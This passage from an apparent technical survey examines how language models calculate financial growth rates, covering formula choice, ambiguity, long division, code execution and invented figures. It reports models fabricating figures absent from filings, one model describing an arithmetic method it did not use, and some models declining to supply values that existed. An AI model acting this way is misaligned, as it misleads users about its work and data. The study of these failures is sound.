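Dividing the change by the absolute value of the earlier loss gets the direction right, but the size of the percentage still means little. A $12 million improvement comes out as 600% and a $30 million improvement as 150%, only because the first company started from a smaller loss ($2 million rather than $20 million). Giving both periods' results and the change in dollars is clearer.

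*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 234 financial and economic indicators, attaches conditions to some of its formulas. A profit margin requires revenue above zero, and return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' equity) requires equity that isn't zero. The condition on equity is too weak, because a company with a loss of $10 million and equity of −$50 million would satisfy it and appear to earn a healthy 20%.

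### When the model doesn't know the formula

A model may use the wrong formula because it hasn't learned the right one, because more than one formula fits the question, or because it builds a calculation from whatever numbers are available. These causes need different remedies, but the final answer alone rarely shows which one caused the error.

In Chen and colleagues' 2021 review of 50 FinQANet errors, missing knowledge accounted for about 42%, roughly as much as numerical reasoning, although many errors involved both.

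One example of missing knowledge is a question about drawn credit lines. The amount drawn is the total credit minus the unused credit, but FinQANet apparently gave the unused credit, written out in dollars, as its answer. The error proportions are a poor guide to current models.

Larger models still get less familiar formulas wrong. In an example from Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to calculate a fund's return on soybean futures, which are contracts to buy soybeans later at an agreed price. After three months, the fund replaced its contract, then priced at 877, with a longer one priced at 883. The model added the price gain (1.387%) to the interest earned (0.150%) and answered 1.537%. The gold answer also includes the effect of moving to the more expensive contract, −0.684%, which brings the return down to 0.853%.

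Giving the model the formula can help. On Tang and colleagues' 238 hardest questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.6% when a search system supplied relevant formulas, written as short programs, halving its error rate. With passages from financial articles instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 81.9%. The gain from formulas would probably be smaller on other questions, because Tang and colleagues generated many of these from the same collection of formulas.

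A model may also use a formula correctly in one direction but make mistakes when working backwards. Suppose revenue grew by 15.0% to $966 million, and the model has to find the earlier revenue. The answer is 966 / 1.15, or $840 million. Subtracting 15.0% from $966 million gives $821 million, which is wrong because the growth rate is a percentage of the earlier revenue.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FinMathBench* with 424 questions in Chinese, based on 148 financial formulas. For each formula, they wrote questions that required solving for different variables. When the models worked in prose, all 40 were less accurate on variables that people seldom solve for, and 32 still were when the models wrote programs. He and colleagues suspect that training data contains many calculations of loan payments but few that work back from the payments to the length of the loan. Rearranging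 a formula is also harder than applying it directly, so unfamiliarity may be only part of the explanation.

Some models also replaced valid but unusual inputs. One question gave a fund's subscription fee as 10.89%, although such fees are normally below 5%. Of the 34 models that mentioned the fee, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. Models could make the same error with growth rates, since growth of 900% is unusual but possible for a company that started with very little revenue.

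### When the question fits more than one formula

A model that can apply every formula can still choose one that the question writer didn't intend. The word "change" often causes trouble because it can mean an amount or a percentage, as in the TAT-QA question about the change in total cost of revenue, whose gold answer was a percentage. Both meanings are common in that dataset. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* sorts 497 of the dataset's calculation questions by their gold derivations, of which 134 are plain subtractions and 100 have the form of a percentage change.

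"Range" is ambiguous too. Tang and colleagues point out that it can mean an interval, such as 70.18 to 81.05, or the difference between its ends, 10.87.

Sometimes a question clearly involves a percentage but doesn't specify the base. In a word problem from *QuestBench* (2025), Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which "increased the value of the house by 150%". The base could be the purchase price or the purchase price plus repairs, and the new value could be 150% or 250% of that base. Depending on the reading, the result ranges from a loss of $10,000 to a profit of $195,000.

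When the figures are percentages, a model also has to choose between a change in percentage points and relative growth. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, can calculate both and instructs the model never to substitute one for the other.

A model could also ask the user which meaning they intend. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its main apps. A growth rate calculated from "operating income" would depend on the same choice. Five models answered 90–95% of the questions correctly when told which meaning the user intended, but the best of them got 28.9% right when it had to find out by asking yes/no questions.

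The difficulty is partly due to how the questions were selected. Wang and colleagues discarded a question if a model found the intended meaning in at least two of ten attempts without being told. In the remaining questions, the most natural reading is therefore usually marked wrong. The 28.9% is evidence that models are bad at finding out what a user means, but it doesn't measure how often they misunderstand an ordinary question.

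### When the model uses whatever numbers are at hand

In other cases the question has one clear meaning, but the model combines the nearest numbers in a way that looks reasonable. In an example from FAITH, a filing reported that an investment fund, Fund V, had paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture. The venture bought Mohawk Commons, a shopping center in Schenectady, New York, for $62.1 million. Zhang and colleagues hid the $20.2 million and asked models to restore it.

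GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price:

62.1 × 0.90 = 55.9

A table in the filing showed that the shopping center had a mortgage, so the investors had to provide only the part of the price that the mortgage didn't cover. Fund V paid 90% of that part. An answer of $55.9 million would make sense if the venture had bought the property without borrowing.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right answer. The table gave the filing company's share of the mortgage as $7.2 million and its share of the property as 18.1%. (This is less than 90%, presumably because the company owned only part of Fund V.) Gemini worked back from these figures:

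| Step | Calculation | Result ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mortgage | 7.2 / 0.181 | 39.7 |
| Price not covered by the mortgage | 62.1 − 39.7 | 22.4 |
| Fund V's 90% share | 22.4 × 0.90 | 20.2 |

The method is sound, but the exact match was partly luck. Dividing 7.2 by 0.181 gives 39.78, which rounds to 39.8, not 39.7. Without intermediate rounding, the final answer is $20.1 million, which would have counted as wrong under FAITH's matching rule. The filing's figures are also rounded, so the method can only narrow the payment to between about $19.7 million and $20.5 million.

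Zhang and colleagues blame a weak understanding of financial concepts and a failure to use the table. The failure to use the table seems the more likely cause. Both models had probably seen many descriptions of property purchases with mortgages, but the sentence contained a percentage and a price that were easy to multiply.

A program can run without errors even when its formula doesn't apply. In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) tested how often systems give a number when they shouldn't. They changed financial questions so that almost none had a single legitimate answer, for example by leaving a convention unspecified, removing a necessary input or asking for something outside the task. One system, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a number for 27.5% of the altered questions, even though it received possible formulas and a prompt listing the problems to check for. The VerifiQuant system,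 which uses the same model but makes each check a separate step before any calculation, gave a number for 10.4%.

The prompted system identified the right problem in 65.4% of cases but took the right action in only 55.8%. For VerifiQuant, the two figures were almost the same, at 76.7% and 75.4%. Separate checks therefore seem more reliable than a longer prompt, although they didn't improve accuracy on ordinary questions.

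### How often the formula is at fault

Estimates of how many errors come from using the wrong formula vary widely across recent studies, partly because the studies use different tasks. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) asks models to apply the terms of credit card agreements, which may not follow a textbook formula. He et al. examined questions that combine three formulas. Yang et al. tested agents, which are models that search for the data themselves and can run code.

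| Study | Errors or questions reviewed | Share with a wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, easy questions | 20 | 5% |
| Tang and colleagues, medium questions | 20 | 30% |
| Tang and colleagues, hard questions | 40 | 35% |
| He and colleagues, three-formula questions | 64 | 53% |
| *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* | 50 | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, agents | 300 | 8.6% |

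Most of these figures are shares of errors, so they depend on how common other kinds of error are. In Yang and colleagues' test, 87.7% of failures began with a data error, such as taking the wrong table entry or mixing up reporting periods, which left 12.3% for all other causes.

The two results are closer as a share of all questions than as a share of failures. DeepSeek-R1 got 14.7% of Tang and colleagues' hard questions wrong, and a wrong formula contributed to 35% of the failures they sampled, which works out to about 5% of all hard questions. Yang and colleagues' best agent got about 60% of final answers wrong. If 8.6% of its failures began with a wrong formula, those failures also make up about 5% of all questions.

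Yang and colleagues recorded only the first error in each failure. They probably missed some arithmetic errors this way, but fewer formula errors, because agents normally choose the formula before doing the arithmetic. About half of the formula errors were partial. For example, some agents used a closing balance where the formula required the average of the opening and closing balances. The 8.6% may still be too low. When an LLM judge assessed the formulas directly, most systems scored above 70%, so there could be many more formula errors.

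He and colleagues classified 64 errors from 58 questions that GPT-4o answered with programs. They chose questions where GPT-4o got all three parts right separately but failed when the parts were combined. It used a wrong formula 34 times, took a wrong value from the question 18 times, and made nine unit errors and three programming errors. He and colleagues say that the model either misunderstood the question or hadn't mastered the mathematics. Misunderstanding seems the better explanation, since GPT-4o had used the same formulas correctly in the separate parts.

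Tang and colleagues give year-over-year growth as an example of their easy questions, so that category is the closest match for growth rates. DeepSeek-R1 got 10.8% of the easy questions wrong, and one of the 20 failures they reviewed had a wrong formula. That suggests roughly one wrong formula per 200 easy questions, but a single case is very weak evidence. *Fin-RATE* can't improve the estimate, because it groups wrong formulas with wrong arithmetic.

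### When a different formula is defensible

An unusual formula can be a valid choice. Dividing the change by the average of the two values gives the same percentage whether the value rises or falls. Revenue that goes from $840 million to $966 million and back rises by 14.0% and then falls by 14.0%, while the usual formula gives a rise of 15.0% and a fall of 13.0%. A closing balance may be a reasonable substitute for an average when the filing doesn't give the opening balance. An analyst may also exclude a newly acquired business to see how fast the rest of the company grew.

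In each case, the answer should state the method used. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that were developed for Indian mutual funds but also suit company filings. A model should use what it knows about the user to work out what the question means. If that isn't enough, it should state the basis of its answer and mention any alternative that would materially change the result. It should ask the user a question only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data can't provide an answer.

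Models often fail to do this. Yadav and colleagues gave three models a single figure with a vague label. In 126 cases the figure was not what the question asked for, and the models answered wrongly in 96 of them. When the same questions came with all the relevant figures, clearly labeled, the models made seven errors in 126 answers. In one example, the figure, labeled "growth," was a month's change in a fund category's assets. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net amount investors had paid in. The actual net amount was about a third of that figure.

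VerifiQuant is stricter and stops to ask whenever the question leaves open a convention that would change the calculation. For growth rates, stating the basis is usually better than asking, because the model can give both answers in one sentence. Asking more questions can also lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues forced GPT-5 to ask four rounds of questions in FinInteract, its accuracy fell from 20.2% to 1.5%.

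A clear answer for the invented company would be "Revenue grew by 15.0% from the earlier year, or by 14.0% measured against the average of the two years." The usual figure should come first, since a hurried reader or a grading program may take only one number. For the company that moved from a loss to a profit, the answer could be "The result improved by $30 million, from a loss of $20 million to a profit of $10 million. A percentage change would not be meaningful."

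## Doing the arithmetic, with and without a calculator

A model that has found the right revenue figures and chosen the right formula still has to subtract and divide. It can write the answer directly or write a short program to compute it. The choice now makes little difference for a simple growth rate, but it can change a model's score by 20 points on calculations with many steps.

### From digits to tokens

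A number reaches a model as one or more tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that models split numbers. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter group, so 966 is one token but 11386 becomes 113 and 86. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to do the same, while Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to use one token per digit.

When digits are grouped in threes, the same token can stand for different amounts. The 113 in 11386 means 11,300, but in 113862 it means 113,000, so the model must account for how many digits follow. GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which left no shorter group at the end. Commas should help, because they split 11,386 into 11 thousands and the remaining 386. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which such separators made GPT-4 more accurate. Filings print these commas,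 but software that extracts the tables may remove them.

Bie and colleagues asked language models to add two numbers without writing out any working, and increased the length of the numbers from one digit to 100. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Most mistakes came from lining up the digits wrongly or from carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10, including 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The tests covered only addition, and few figures in a filing have more than 12 digits.

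### Rough size and last digit

Interpretability researchers study the signals inside a model as it calculates, and alter them to see which ones affect the answer. Much of their work on arithmetic concerns small additions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, one pathway produces a rough sum, near 92. Another determines that the last digit must be 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95. If a user then asks how the model got the answer, its reply describes the school method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of how it calculated.

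Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar mix of size and last digit in three older open models. These models represent a number from 0 to 99 partly as a position on a line, which gives its size, and partly as positions on several circles. On one circle the positions repeat every ten numbers, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position that gives the last digit. Adding works like turning the hand of a clock. This description fitted addition well, but it fitted less well when the models divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, so division probably relies on something more.

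In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined all four operations, also in older open models. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general procedure like the ones taught in school. For 226 − 68, one rule responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and another responds to an even first number. Together, the rules favor 158. When a model got an answer wrong, it usually had enough relevant rules, but they favored the right answer too weakly.

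The answers in that study had to fit in a single token, so its divisions could include 840 / 7 but not 126 / 840. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a more orderly account, in which separate groups of components produce each digit of the result. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two accounts as complementary. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Nikankin and colleagues tested division with a decimal answer, which growth rates require.

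### Why division is harder

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls division the hardest elementary operation because a model struggles to do all the steps of long division in a single pass, without writing them down. Each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by all the digits before it, and finding the digit takes an estimate, a multiplication and a subtraction. By contrast, each digit in column addition depends on the digits above it and a carry from the right.

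The invented company's growth rate is an easy case. Each row below adds a zero to the previous remainder and divides again:

| Division | Digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 126 / 840 | 0 | 126 |
| 1,260 / 840 | 1 | 420 |
| 4,200 / 840 | 5 | 0 |

The digits give 0.15, or 15%. TAT-QA's gaming example is more awkward, because the model has to divide an increase of 1,033 by 10,353. Suppose that it carries one too many when it multiplies 10,353 by 9, and gets 94,177 instead of 93,177:

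| Decimal place | Correct division | Digit | Remainder | Division after the slip | Digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,330 / 10,353 | 0 | 10,330 | 10,330 / 10,353 | 0 | 10,330 |
| Second | 103,300 / 10,353 | 9 | 10,123 | 103,300 / 10,353 | 9 | **9,123** |
| Third | 101,230 / 10,353 | 9 | 8,053 | 91,230 / 10,353 | 8 | 8,406 |
| Fourth | 80,530 / 10,353 | 7 | 8,059 | 84,060 / 10,353 | 8 | 1,236 |
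| Fifth | 80,590 / 10,353 | 7 | 8,119 | 12,360 / 10,353 | 1 | 2,007 |

The correct answer is 9.98%, and the slip turns it into 9.88%. The model does every later step correctly, but the error carries through to the answer. A grader with a 2% tolerance would accept that answer, and one with a 0.2% tolerance would not. A slip in the subtraction can cause a larger error. If the model gets an increase of 1,133 instead of 1,033, growth comes out at 10.9%.

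A model that writes only the answer can't correct an early digit either. If the answer is 9.98 and the model has already written "9.8", adding more digits won't fix the error.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, report how GPT-4, a model from 2023, did on 100 problems of each kind when asked for the answer:

| Digits in each number | Subtraction | Division |
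|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |
| 4 | 96% | 6% |
| 5 | 99% | 0% |

A growth rate needs one subtraction and one division, so almost all the risk of error was in the division. Some of the failures may be due to the number of decimal places graders required, because two random five-digit numbers rarely divide evenly.

Qiu and colleagues trained small networks only on arithmetic to see where division goes wrong. Their simplest network had to divide eight-digit numbers and give a six-digit answer directly. It got the first digit right 98.7% of the time, the third 45.8% and the fifth 10.5%, about the rate of guessing. It got the whole answer right 1.2% of the time. A growth rate such as 15.0% needs three correct digits.

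The last digit was right 90.5% of the time, but only because these divisions left no remainder. For example, if the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor in 6, the answer must end in 4 or 9. Calculating a growth rate usually leaves a remainder, so this shortcut wouldn't help. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports that language models do poorly on the middle digits when they multiply.

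### What written steps change

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it writes down a remainder, it can read that remainder when it produces the next digit, and no longer has to complete the whole division in one pass. Qiu and colleagues taught their network to write each digit and remainder in turn, much as in the tables above:

| Network | Correct divisions |
|---|---|
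| One layer, answer only | 1.2% |
| More layers, answer only | 65.1% |
| One layer, written steps | 83.9% |
| More layers, written steps | 100% |

Maps of the network's attention, which show the parts of the text it draws on, confirm that it used the earlier remainders. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), training on digit-by-digit long division similarly raised accuracy from 4% to 60% on development tests. These networks are tiny compared with GPT-5 or Claude, so the results explain why working in steps helps but don't show how often a commercial model makes mistakes.

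Models write from left to right, which suits the written steps of long division because they start with the leftmost digit, whereas multiplication on paper starts from the right. When Qiu and colleagues made their deeper network write its answers backwards, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 99.9% on multiplication but fell from 65.1% to 30.1% on division.

Writing out more steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time and never checks its work, it will get all ten right 0.99^10, or about 90%, of the time. Bie and colleagues found that mistakes in carrying digits during addition follow roughly this pattern, with each difficult carry adding a separate risk. Reasoning models, which companies train to write out many steps before they answer, often check a result in several ways. This catches some mistakes but uses far more tokens.

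### From FinQA's operations to Python

In 2021, FinQANet wrote programs for a computer to run instead of doing the arithmetic itself. It scored 61.24%, against 0.30% for a version that gave the number directly. But Chen and colleagues had to train it on thousands of example programs written in a special language.

Program-of-thought prompting uses an ordinary programming language instead, usually Python. Wenhu Chen, one of FinQA's authors, and three colleagues published the method in 2023. Large models have already seen a great deal of Python in training, so they need only an instruction to answer with a program. For the invented company, the program could be:

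```python
earlier = 840
later = 966
growth = (later - earlier) / earlier * 100
print(round(growth, 1))
```

The computer prints 15.0. The variable names make the program easier to check than `subtract(966, 840), divide(#0, 840)`. Python can also handle loops, dates and cube roots.

With program-of-thought prompting, the researcher chooses to have the model use code. Many current models can run code partway through an answer without being told when to. Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this option in their addition tests, and it usually wrote a short Python script. It was the only system they tested whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers grew. It still made some errors because it either ran no code or copied the result wrongly.

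### Written reasoning against code

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on FinanceReasoning, their set of 2,238 financial questions. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 answered with written reasoning, usually called chain of thought, and with Python programs. The 1,000 easy questions, which include year-over-year growth, take at most two steps. The 238 hard ones take about eight steps and involve ten or more variables. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

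| Model | Easy, written | Easy, code | Hard, written | Hard, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 88.0 | no result | 81.1 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.7 | 88.4 | 68.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 88.1 | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 84.8 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.5 | 74.9 | 63.5 | 61.8 |

Of the 12 models scored both with and without code on the easy questions, six did better with code, by at most 1.7 points, and six did worse. Even for models of that period, a calculator made little difference to calculations as short as a growth rate.

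On the hard questions, 12 of the 13 models did better with code, and Llama 3.3 gained 21 points. The exception was QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental model that did worse with code at every level of difficulty, probably because it wrote poor programs.

DeepSeek-R1 gained only 2.1 points on the hard questions because its long written reasoning was already fairly accurate. But it used 742,000 tokens on the hard set, while GPT-4o with code scored slightly higher and used 54,000.

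Tang and colleagues also split the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1 planned the solution, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the plan into a program and ignored any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. This raised accuracy on the hard questions from 83.2% to 87.8%.

One of these questions asks how much of a $250,000 mortgage a borrower repays in the first year, not counting interest. DeepSeek-R1 alone calculated a remaining balance of $245,366.50 instead of $245,403.05. That balance was only 0.015% too low, but subtracting it from $250,000 gave a repayment of $4,634, which is 0.8% too high. Claude's program returned the correct repayment, $4,597. Rounded revenues distort a growth rate in the same way as the small error in the balance distorted the repayment.

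### A library of formulas

Code doesn't help a model that has the wrong formula. Tang and colleagues added formulas to some prompts, taking them from their library of 3,133 Python functions. GPT-4o drafted the functions from articles on Investopedia, a financial reference site, and experts corrected them. Each function comes with a description, a list of inputs and notes on when it applies.

The functions helped GPT-4o, which was writing programs, more than DeepSeek-R1, which was reasoning in prose:

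| Added to the prompt, hard questions | GPT-4o, code | DeepSeek-R1, written |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Ten passages from articles | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Three functions, simple search | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Three functions, best search method | 91.6% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o's starting score is one question lower here than in the main comparison. GPT-4o could copy a function almost directly into its program, which may explain the larger gain. The best search method had a model write the search query and then choose among 30 results, but a simple search provided most of the improvement.

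In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to calculate how much a fund gained from its choice of securities. It weighted the returns by the benchmark's holdings and got 4.0%. With the library's function, it used the fund's own holdings and got the expected 5.6%. The arithmetic was right both times, so a calculator would not have changed the first answer. Analysts use both weightings, so the function may have supplied the question writer's convention rather than knowledge the model lacked.

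### What a calculator leaves

Code removes slips in carrying and division. It also avoids rounding between steps, as long as the model doesn't round the figures before entering them. But the model still has to choose the sign, the unit and whether to report 0.15 or 15%, and the code can contain mistakes. If the model picks the wrong base or takes a figure from the wrong row, the result will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

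### How much of the remaining error is arithmetic

Tang and colleagues reviewed 80 of DeepSeek-R1's failures and found calculation errors in 32 (40%). The share was 45% on easy questions, 40% on medium ones and 37.5% on hard ones. They say that these failures came from runs with code, but this can't be right for the hard questions, because the review covers 40 hard failures and DeepSeek-R1 had only 35 with code. It had exactly 40 with written reasoning, and the examples in the paper are written reasoning too.

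The 40% also overstates the role of arithmetic, because it includes errors in units, signs, percentage formats and rounding. If 45% of the easy failures had been slips that a computer could prevent, code should have raised DeepSeek-R1's score on those questions from 89.8% to about 94%, but the score fell slightly. Code may have introduced new errors, but it seems more likely that many of the original errors were in format or rounding.

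Arithmetic probably mattered more on hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 combined with Claude answered 11 more questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1 alone. Tang and colleagues say the combination corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors, which is 11 out of 12. Those 12 errors would be about 30% of the 40 failures.

Even this share depends on the tolerance. The mortgage answer was 0.8% too high. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 rounded its intermediate results too much and priced an option at $5.44 instead of $5.46, which is 0.4% too low. Both count as errors under Tang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.2%, but a grader that allowed 1% would accept them.

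When a computer does the calculation, arithmetic accounts for very few of the counted errors. Of the 64 errors that He and colleagues found in GPT-4o's programs, 52 came from wrong formulas or wrong values. In Yang and colleagues' review of agents that could run code, the first error was wrong data or a wrong formula in 96.3% of failures. Some of those failures may also include a later arithmetic error, but correcting it alone would not have made the answer right.

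## Growth figures with no basis in the filing

Some answers have no calculation behind them that anyone could repeat, unlike a growth rate that uses the wrong base or a figure from the wrong row. The table shows three such answers for the invented company. In the first two rows, the model has only a page that gives the latest revenue, $966 million, but not the previous year's.

| What the model does | Answer | What is wrong |
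|---|---|---|
| Makes up a rate | 12% | The page has no earlier revenue |
| Remembers $870 million from the previous annual report | 11.0% | The figure isn't on the page, and the company has since restated it |
| Has both revenues and writes 126 / 840 = 0.15, then reports 18% | 18% | The working gives 15% |

Nothing on the page contradicts the 12% growth figure. It implies earlier revenue of $862.5 million (966 / 1.12), which is possible, so a reader would need another filing to show that the figure is wrong.

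For FAITH, Zhang and colleagues told their labeling models to call a figure unanswerable if no method could derive it from the tables. Taken literally, that test is too easy to pass, because a table with 20 figures has 380 ordered pairs, each with a percentage change, and a made-up 12% may match one of them by chance. The test also has to require that the calculation fit the question.

Models sometimes invent figures even when the filing has the right ones. In an example from *Fin-RATE*, a model had to compare a company's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) across two years. It made up the values instead of taking them from the balance sheet, and got the direction of the change wrong.

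### Remembered revenue

Models can reproduce some companies' revenue from their training data. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked four models 197,011 questions about the revenue of US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022, without supplying any documents. Llama-3-70B came within 10% of the true figure for 54% of companies in 2017, but only 6% in 1995.

A 10% margin is far too wide for calculating growth. A model passes the test if it recalls the invented company's $840 million as anything from $756 million to $924 million, but growth calculated from that figure could be anywhere from 4.5% to 27.8%.

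Wrong figures were also more likely for large companies. When a company's market value was ten times higher, Llama-3-70B's odds of giving a right answer were about 2.7 times higher and its odds of giving a wrong figure were about a fifth higher, while it was less likely to decline to answer. Newer models may remember more than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, but a user who supplies a filing usually wants the figures in it.

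### Working that gives a different answer

*RusFinChain* (2026), a set of finance problems in Russian, compares each step of a model's working with a reference solution. In one case, the steps scored 0.85 out of 1 but the final answer was wrong. Arithmetic mistakes often came in the last step, after correct reasoning. *FinChain* (2025), which also checks the steps, found that weaker models were more likely to include steps that the question didn't support, while stronger ones failed mainly on arithmetic and formulas.

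*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an error rate for current models. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings. For each calculated figure, a scoring program reran the model's formula on the model's own inputs and checked whether the result matched the answer. The program compared copied figures with the cited source.

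Claude passed this check on 99.0% of scored figures, GPT-6 on 98.8% and DeepSeek on 95.2%. The working therefore contradicts the answer in at most about 1% of the scored figures from Claude and GPT-6, and 5% of DeepSeek's. A computer evaluated the formulas, which removed most opportunities for a mismatch, so a model that does its own arithmetic would probably do worse.

The check also doesn't test whether a change has the right sign. Of 350 changes that passed it and had a stated direction, 20 went the opposite way from the reference answer.

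### Whether models decline to answer

When the filing lacks a necessary figure, the model should say so. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, call this "true refusal" and call an answer given without the evidence "false acceptance". They found false acceptances among the failures of a Korean financial service already in use.

Unlike FinQA and TAT-QA, Nandula's test can measure how often models give figures with no basis in the filing, because 125 of its questions ask for figures missing from the three pages supplied. The ten small models correctly answered "not found" 1,168 times out of 1,250, or 93% of the time. Gemma-3-12B did worst, at 77.6%. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 scored 100%, but a model that always answered "not found" would have too, and Nemotron got only 42.3% of the answerable questions right. The response format offered "not found" as an option, which probably raised the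 scores.

Of the 82 other responses, 73 passed every automatic check. Each of these quoted a real line from one of the pages, and the line contained the number in the answer. For a growth rate, a model could use a number from another row in place of the missing year's figure, and the answer would still have a real quotation and correct arithmetic.

Larger models have also struggled. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, gave 24 models tasks based on 10-Ks, then withheld the document or replaced it with an irrelevant one. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best combined score for coping with badly worded questions and damaged text, but it fabricated information in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. Almost all the models handled an irrelevant document better than no document. They also invented more when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when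 asked a question. The model that declined most reliably came from Writer, the company that ran the test.

A model that is good at finding figures in a document may still make up figures that aren't there. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored above 90% on facts that were in the documents but made up answers to nearly half of the questions about missing information. Training a model to reason may not help. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that such training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, across 20 mostly non-financial datasets.

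In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information from exam-style finance questions. In one original question, a bond's yield was expected to fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The altered version omitted the size of the fall, and GPT-5.1-mini picked 25 from four options with a stated confidence of 85. Dai and colleagues conclude that general models tend to guess. But the paper's scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-OSS-20B got 69.67% on the original English questions and 86.65% on the altered ones, which should have been harder.

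NumTrace tested newer large models. Claude declined to supply 17.4% of the items requested, GPT-6 17.8% and DeepSeek 3.3%. At most about 7% of the items had no value to report, so Claude and GPT-6 declined many items that did have a value. This may have been reasonable, because the search often failed to find all the necessary text. DeepSeek used the same search system and was probably missing similar amounts of text, but it more often answered anyway. It also had the highest share of real figures attributed to the wrong company, period or measure.

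Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each model declined to answer specifically when a value was missing. The best models of 2026 clearly do decline, but it isn't known how reliably they do so when asked for a growth rate without the earlier year's figure.

### Training that taught a model to invent figures

Extra training on financial text can make invention much more common, at least in a small model. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested three versions of Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023:

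- **Released:** the model as its developer published it.
- **Prose-trained:** the same model after training on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks.
- **Calculation-trained:** the prose-trained model after further training on 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations.

Each version summarized the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-Ks. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some contained percentages. Li and Liu sorted invented content into three levels, according to how hard it is to detect. The table gives the share of summaries flagged at each level:

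| Level and example | How to detect it | Released | Prose-trained | Calculation-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: "USD 1.3 billion" | look for currency amounts and check the source | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: "3.3 billion" | extract other amounts and check the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: "maintained stable debt levels" | interpret the claim | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

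Most of the released model's apparent errors were false alarms. The model had copied real amounts, or phrases such as "remained stable", from the 10-Ks. The difference between the released and trained models is therefore larger than the table shows.

The trained models repeated certain figures in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the prose-trained model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the calculation-trained model's. The released model used neither figure. The synthetic training examples are the most likely source, but Li and Liu didn't trace the figures to them.

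One of the real texts gave 142% growth for NVIDIA's data center revenue but no dollar amounts. The released model kept the 142%. The prose-trained model reported company revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13%. The calculation-trained model gave the same revenue, with growth of 11% for the company and 14% for data centers.

Li and Liu are inconsistent about which of the three levels covers invented growth rates like these. Their introduction lists "growth of 11%" as covert-explicit, but a note under their definitions classifies percentages as covert-implicit. The phrase appeared in 9% of the prose-trained model's summaries, but only 3.8% of its summaries were flagged as covert-implicit. More than half of the summaries containing the phrase were therefore not flagged at that level, although most were probably flagged for an invented dollar amount. The study has no separate rate for invented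 growth figures.

### More training or different training?

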